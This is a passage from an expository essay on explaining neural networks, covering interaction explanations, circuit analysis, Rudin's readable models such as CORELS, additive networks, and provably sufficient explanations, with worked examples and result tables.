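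In 2024, Ren and colleagues described a network's inference on a sample as provably equivalent to a logical model with a small number of interactions. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, were more modest. They conceded that their explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN [artificial neural network] models" and recommended it as a concise and intuitive perspective. This concession brings the group closer to Rudin, who would call such a model a summary of predictions. But in the same paper they still suggest, because the outputs match closely, that interactions can be regarded as the network's primitive inference patterns, a conclusion the match alone doesn't support.

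### Tracing circuits inside the network

Researchers who study circuits try to describe the steps a network takes to compute its outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons and connections that contains a path from input to output. Researchers look for a circuit that can replace the whole network on some task, then try to explain what each part computes.

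Researchers can test an explanation of how a network works by changing values inside the network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) requires the explanation to still match the network after corresponding changes to the internal variables of both. This kind of test can tell Count from Pairs. If the explanation is "it counts the symptoms", raising the internal total from 1 to 2 for a patient with only a fever should make the program flag them, and in Count it does. Pairs has no total to raise, and its three checks all give 0 both for a patient with one symptom and for a patient with none, so nobody could work out the count from them.

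Several explanations can still pass tests of a network's internals. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute XOR as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in more than one place. A match meant that changing the algorithm's internal values always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They also found many circuits in the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit.

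XOR has only four possible inputs, so a test has few chances to rule out an explanation. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a similar result for language models from three families answering ordinary questions. More than one group of neurons could be sufficient for the same behaviour. Circuit research also has a version of the baseline problem, because the result depended on how the researchers switched neurons off. Setting a neuron to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing its value with one from another input.

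Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. That may be true, but these experiments show that current tests don't always identify it. Some of the differences between explanations are also harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is a trivial interpretation of itself, and that describing a circuit at different levels of abstraction gives different interpretations, all correct. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations of one network as long as each helps them predict or control what the network does.

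The kind of explanation someone needs depends on what they want to do. A hospital that wants to know whether its network responds to the label on an X-ray can hide the label and compare the outputs, even if the manufacturer keeps the network's weights secret. An engineer who wants to remove that response without retraining the whole network has to find out where it arises, which a list of interactions doesn't show.

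## Explanations that hold by construction or by proof

A list of interactions can match a network's outputs without describing its steps. Researchers can get a symbolic explanation that people can rely on in two other ways. They can build a model from readable parts, so that the explanation is the model's own computation, or they can prove a statement about an ordinary network, such as "with this income and this debt, the network rejects the loan application whatever the applicant's age".

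### Three rules in place of COMPAS

Rudin's main example of a readable model comes from an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
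3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, but Rudin reports that it and the rule-based model have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data. A defendant can apply the rules in seconds and see what to object to. For example, the first rule predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those who have never committed an offence.

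The comparison provides little evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. To show that simple models can be as accurate as machine learning, she relies on other studies, which found that standard and interpretable methods predict rearrest about equally well across many types of crime.

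CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

λ sets how much an extra rule must reduce the error to justify a longer list. If λ is 0.01, the reduction must be at least one percentage point. Suppose a list of three rules is wrong 34% of the time and a list of five is wrong 33% of the time. Adding 0.01 per rule to each error rate gives totals of 0.37 and 0.38, so CORELS selects the shorter list.

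Older algorithms add conditions one at a time and then prune them, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS proves that no other list has a lower total. Checking every list could take longer than the age of the universe, but theorems rule out most lists in advance. The search took less than a minute on the Florida data.

A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, produces a points system of the kind doctors use. In one that predicts rearrest within three years, being aged 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and the other points depend on prior arrests. With no prior arrests, a 20-year-old scores 1, for an estimated risk of 50%, and a 45-year-old scores −1, for an estimated risk of 11.9%.

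### Do readable models predict less well?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. A few good examples are enough to support that claim, but her advice to courts and hospitals depends on the stronger claim that the conflict is rare or small in the decisions they make.

Her own experience supports the stronger claim for tables of meaningful quantities. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

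Rudin also explains why a simple model might often be nearly as accurate as the best one. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that come close to the best accuracy. If the data are limited, many different models may fit them about equally well, and a large, varied set of models probably includes a simple one. This argument doesn't guarantee a good simple model, and it is weaker for tasks like recognising objects, where the input nearly determines the answer and fewer models may come close to the best.

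The opposite view is still common. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that more accurate models are generally less interpretable. Rudin complains that a well-known chart of this trend, from the American defence research agency DARPA, was not based on data.

Studies that measured the difference in performance between black-box and readable models mostly found it small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which the black-box models were more accurate, but by a limited margin. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black-box model's AUC was higher by 0.017.

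*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable on tabular data. It matched every black-box model in its main comparison on two datasets, but did worse than a leading black-box network on another. It beat simpler interpretable models on nearly every dataset. These results support Rudin's view that careful design can recover most of the accuracy, but they also mean the simpler models had lost some.

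These results are hard to combine because a three-rule list and a specially designed network can both count as "interpretable". *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers lack an objective measure of interpretability, which makes any trade-off hard to observe. Readable models can also take more effort to produce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra effort and argues that in high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model is worth an analyst's time.

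Rudin reports that image networks like the bird recogniser described earlier have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from, although they are harder to train.

Text is harder. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that making a large language model readable throughout would reduce what it can represent. A d-dimensional space has only d exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, which language models use to store far more concepts than they have dimensions. If every direction had to stand for one readable concept, most of that capacity would be lost. The argument is theoretical, and Yang does not measure how much worse such a model would perform.

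Yang proposes readable checkpoints instead. A customer-service agent, for example, could compute a refund as an explicit amount that a person can check and change before the agent pays it. The steps between checkpoints would remain opaque. Yang acknowledges that most existing systems of this type use small networks and handle only one narrow task.

### Rudin's proposals for regulators

Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

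Both respond to a commercial problem. A company that charges for each prediction has little reason to look for three rules that anyone can use for free. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public. She also doubts that a legal right to an explanation is enough, because the European Union's data protection law does not make clear whether the explanation must be accurate.

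The ban would be hard to apply when the models are close but not equal in accuracy. Given a gap of 0.017 in AUC, for example, a company could say that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under the reporting rule, a regulator would see both figures and could decide whether the difference justifies using the opaque model. Neither rule works well unless somebody seriously tries to build the interpretable model, though Rudin expects organisations that report a careless attempt to face criticism. She also warns that applying the ban too widely could discourage companies from developing useful systems.

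### A network made of interactions

The Shanghai group has built its own readable model, *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), a network in which each unit computes one AND interaction. A unit takes a weighted sum of certain earlier units, but outputs zero if any of them is zero. Hiding one part of the input therefore sets every unit that depends on it to zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units.

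The earlier example with parts a, b and c had AND effects of a = 1, c = 2, ac = 3 and abc = 0.5. A HarsanyiNet could produce the same outputs as that example with four units, one for each effect. Hiding b would switch off only the abc unit and lower the output from 6.5 to 6. A single run shows the value of every unit, so nobody would need to run the network on all eight masked versions of the input.

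This removes the problem of the two clinic programs, Count and Pairs, which had identical interactions but took different steps. In a HarsanyiNet, the effect of 3 belongs to a particular unit. An engineer who sets that unit's output weight to zero removes only that effect.

The design guarantees when a unit is active, but doesn't make the size of its effect easy to understand. The 3 may come from several layers of arithmetic on the values of a and c, and a reader could not tell what it would become if a were slightly larger. The list of effects can also be long. The team's version for tables had 300 units, and its version for images had 2,560 after grouping units at the same position. The team aimed to calculate exact Shapley values in one run, which it achieved, rather than to keep the list short.

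On chest X-rays, HarsanyiNet was 96.75% accurate, compared with 96.3% for a specialised network. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, it was 95.48% accurate, compared with 97.9% for an ordinary network, so it made about twice as many mistakes. HarsanyiNet took about twice as long to train as an ordinary network of the same size. In both image tests, an ordinary pretrained network first computed features from the pixels, and HarsanyiNet took those features as its inputs. Its units therefore describe combinations of features, but they don't explain how the features were computed.

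### Additive networks

A neural additive model limits interactions in a simpler way. It gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each fᵢ depends on one number, so a person can plot it as a curve. Every interaction between two or more inputs is zero, whatever the baseline. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies additive networks that also have terms for pairs or larger groups. If the largest terms are pairs, a model with ten inputs can have at most 55 AND effects, ten single and 45 paired. This design guarantees the sparsity that the Shanghai group has to measure in ordinary networks.

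People can still misread the curves. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows a case from a credit dataset where one feature seems to settle a positive decision by itself, although small changes to either of two others could reverse it. Ruling out such mistakes requires proving which features are enough to guarantee the decision.

### When a few features are enough

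A *sufficient explanation* is a set of features that guarantees a prediction. If those features keep their values, the prediction stays the same however the other features vary within a stated range. The range might let each of the other features change by at most 0.1, or take any possible value.

Suppose an additive model approves a loan when the score is zero or more, and an applicant scores 5. Within the allowed range, changes in income could lower the score by up to 4, changes in debt by up to 2, and changes in years of employment by up to 2. If income stays fixed, the other two can lower the score by at most 4, to 1, so the loan is still approved and income alone is a sufficient explanation.

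A common method starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time, freeing each one if the prediction remains guaranteed. If income comes first, it can be freed, since 5 − 4 = 1. Debt must then stay fixed, because 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, and so must employment. Neither debt nor employment can be dropped from the resulting set, but the smallest set has only one feature.

For an additive model, the smallest set of features is easy to find once we know how much each feature could lower the score. Bassan and colleagues sort the features by that amount, then free as many as possible, starting with the least harmful. A binary search finds the stopping point, so 1,000 features would need only about ten further checks. The sorting takes more work, because software called a verifier has to prove limits on each small network's output.

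### Why interactions make the search hard

Losses no longer simply add up when terms share a feature. Refaeli and colleagues give an example with three features, each 0 or 1, and a model that adds a term for x₁ and x₂ to a term for x₂ and x₃. With x₁ and x₃ fixed at 1, the terms are:

| x₂ | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, so x₁ and x₃ are a sufficient explanation. Someone who took the worst case for each term separately would get −2 − 2 = −4 and wrongly conclude that changing x₂ could reverse the prediction. That worst case is impossible because it requires x₂ to be both 0 and 1.

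In an ordinary network, any feature may interact with any other, and finding the smallest sufficient set is hard for two reasons. First, n features have 2ⁿ possible sets, or about a million for 20 features. Second, checking even one set is hard because the verifier must show that no permitted change to the free features reverses the prediction. This check is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The whole search is one level higher in complexity, in the class Σ₂ᵖ, and under standard assumptions it can require exponentially many of these checks.

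Refaeli and colleagues prove that the search is just as hard, in this sense, for additive networks in which each interaction term involves at most a fixed number of features. They then describe two ways to avoid this difficulty.

One option is to demand a stronger guarantee, that the prediction must hold even if each term has its own worst-case value for a shared feature. This would reject the set in the example, but any set that passes is sufficient. The other is to restrict which features interact. If features that share terms, directly or through other features, form only small groups, an algorithm can treat each group as one term. The groups share no features, so their losses add up again and the algorithm finds the smallest ordinary sufficient set.

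In both cases the number of rounds of checking grows only in proportion to the size of the model, though each round still includes problems that are hard in the worst case. The table gives average results for models with small groups, with features allowed to change by up to 0.1. "One at a time" is the common method described above.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Features in smallest set | Features, one at a time | Time for smallest set | Time, one at a time |
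|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.0% | 19.7% | 31.5% | 40 s | 1,334 s |
| German credit | 72.5% | 31.3% | 66.3% | 216 s | 3,064 s |
| HELOC (home loans) | 74.1% | 21.1% | 55.2% | 710 s | 2,991 s |
| California housing | 87.8% | 15.7% | 16.9% | 50 s | 10 s |

A better feature order helped the common method on COMPAS, where it reached 23.7% in 168 seconds. The stronger guarantee did not reliably produce smaller sets than the common method did.

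Across nine datasets, models with restricted groups were at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate than models with a term for every pair, and on some datasets they were more accurate. This fits Rudin's view of tabular data, though both designs are restricted and neither was compared with a black box. The proofs also concern only what the model predicts, not whether its predictions are correct, and the COMPAS model is wrong about a third of the time.

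### Proofs about ordinary networks

Ordinary networks allow proofs too, but usually not of the smallest set. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, free pixels in an image to vary while a verifier checks whether the prediction could change. The verifier may prove that the prediction can't change, find an altered image that changes it, or run out of time. The table shows their average results for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each.

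| Nonlinear units in network | Images tested | Largest change per pixel | Time per image | Pixels in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 21 seconds | 71 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 48 seconds | 83 |
| 24,600 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 minutes | 255, of which 94 undecided |
| 230,000 | 3 | 0.25 | 74 minutes | 457, of which 249 undecided |

A pixel is undecided if the verifier ran out of time, so the pixel may not be needed. For the two larger networks, the team used a new definition that separates undecided pixels from those for which the verifier found a changed prediction. Under the older definition, the largest network took more than seven hours per small colour photograph.

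The last row is impressive as verification but not very useful as an explanation, because a reader who learns that 457 of 784 pixels guarantee the label "3" still knows little about why. Unlike most networks in use, that network was also trained specifically to provably resist small changes.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) proves statements about regions of inputs instead. Suppose a model rates a patient as high-risk when their age plus a quarter of their cholesterol level is at least 110. The statement "age at least 55 and cholesterol at least 220" guarantees a high-risk rating, but it leaves out a 70-year-old with a cholesterol level of 200, whom the model also rates as high-risk. A formula that relates age to cholesterol can cover this patient too.

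To find such a formula, the team writes the network as a set of logical constraints and adds the claim that the patient is *not* high-risk. The patient's values contradict these constraints. A technique called Craig interpolation uses the proof of this contradiction to derive a more general condition that also contradicts them. The network therefore rates every input that meets this condition as high-risk.

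For a heart-attack model with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, computing a formula took about 0.04 seconds per patient, and the formula typically had 51 inequalities. Simplifying one version of the formula reduced it to about four inequalities but took 17 seconds. For a network with 200 hidden neurons trained on digits, computing a formula took about 10 seconds. The formula usually had 209 inequalities, and most attempts to simplify it ran out of time. One variant of the method returned a region containing only the original input, which is a valid proof but gives no new information.

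### What a person affected by a decision learns

A loan applicant who can read the bank's rules learns the most. They can check their own entries, see which changes would reverse the decision, and confirm that the same rules apply to everyone else.

A proof about an opaque model might show that, given a refused applicant's income and debts, no permitted change to their age or job history would have led to approval. The applicant would know that correcting a mistake in their job history wouldn't help, but not how much more they would have to earn. A proved region can give a better idea of how much, since it may include a range of incomes. Leaving the region still doesn't guarantee approval, because it may not include every case the model refuses.

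This kind of statement also avoids one of the main difficulties with local explanations, that people often don't know which cases they hold for. The proof specifies the cases, but it doesn't show how the model works inside. In the clinic example, fever and cough are enough to flag a patient under both Count and Pairs, so the same proof is correct for both programs.

A list of interactions shows the applicant how strongly each feature or combination raised or lowered the score compared with a baseline, which the proofs leave out. But it can't distinguish the two earlier loan models, which both gave an income of £50,000 an effect of 6, even though one model's score keeps rising beyond that income and the other's falls. A verifier can distinguish them. If approval requires 5.5 points, it could prove that the rising model approves the applicant at every income from £50,000 to £60,000. It would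 also find that the falling model rejects the applicant at £60,000, where the score is only 5.

Interactions are much easier to obtain for large models, because researchers only have to run the model on masked inputs. Zhang and colleagues calculated them for language models with up to 14 billion parameters, while the largest network De Palma and colleagues tested had about 17 million. De Palma's group also limits its method to networks with one simple type of nonlinear unit, and says the method may need substantial changes to work on text.
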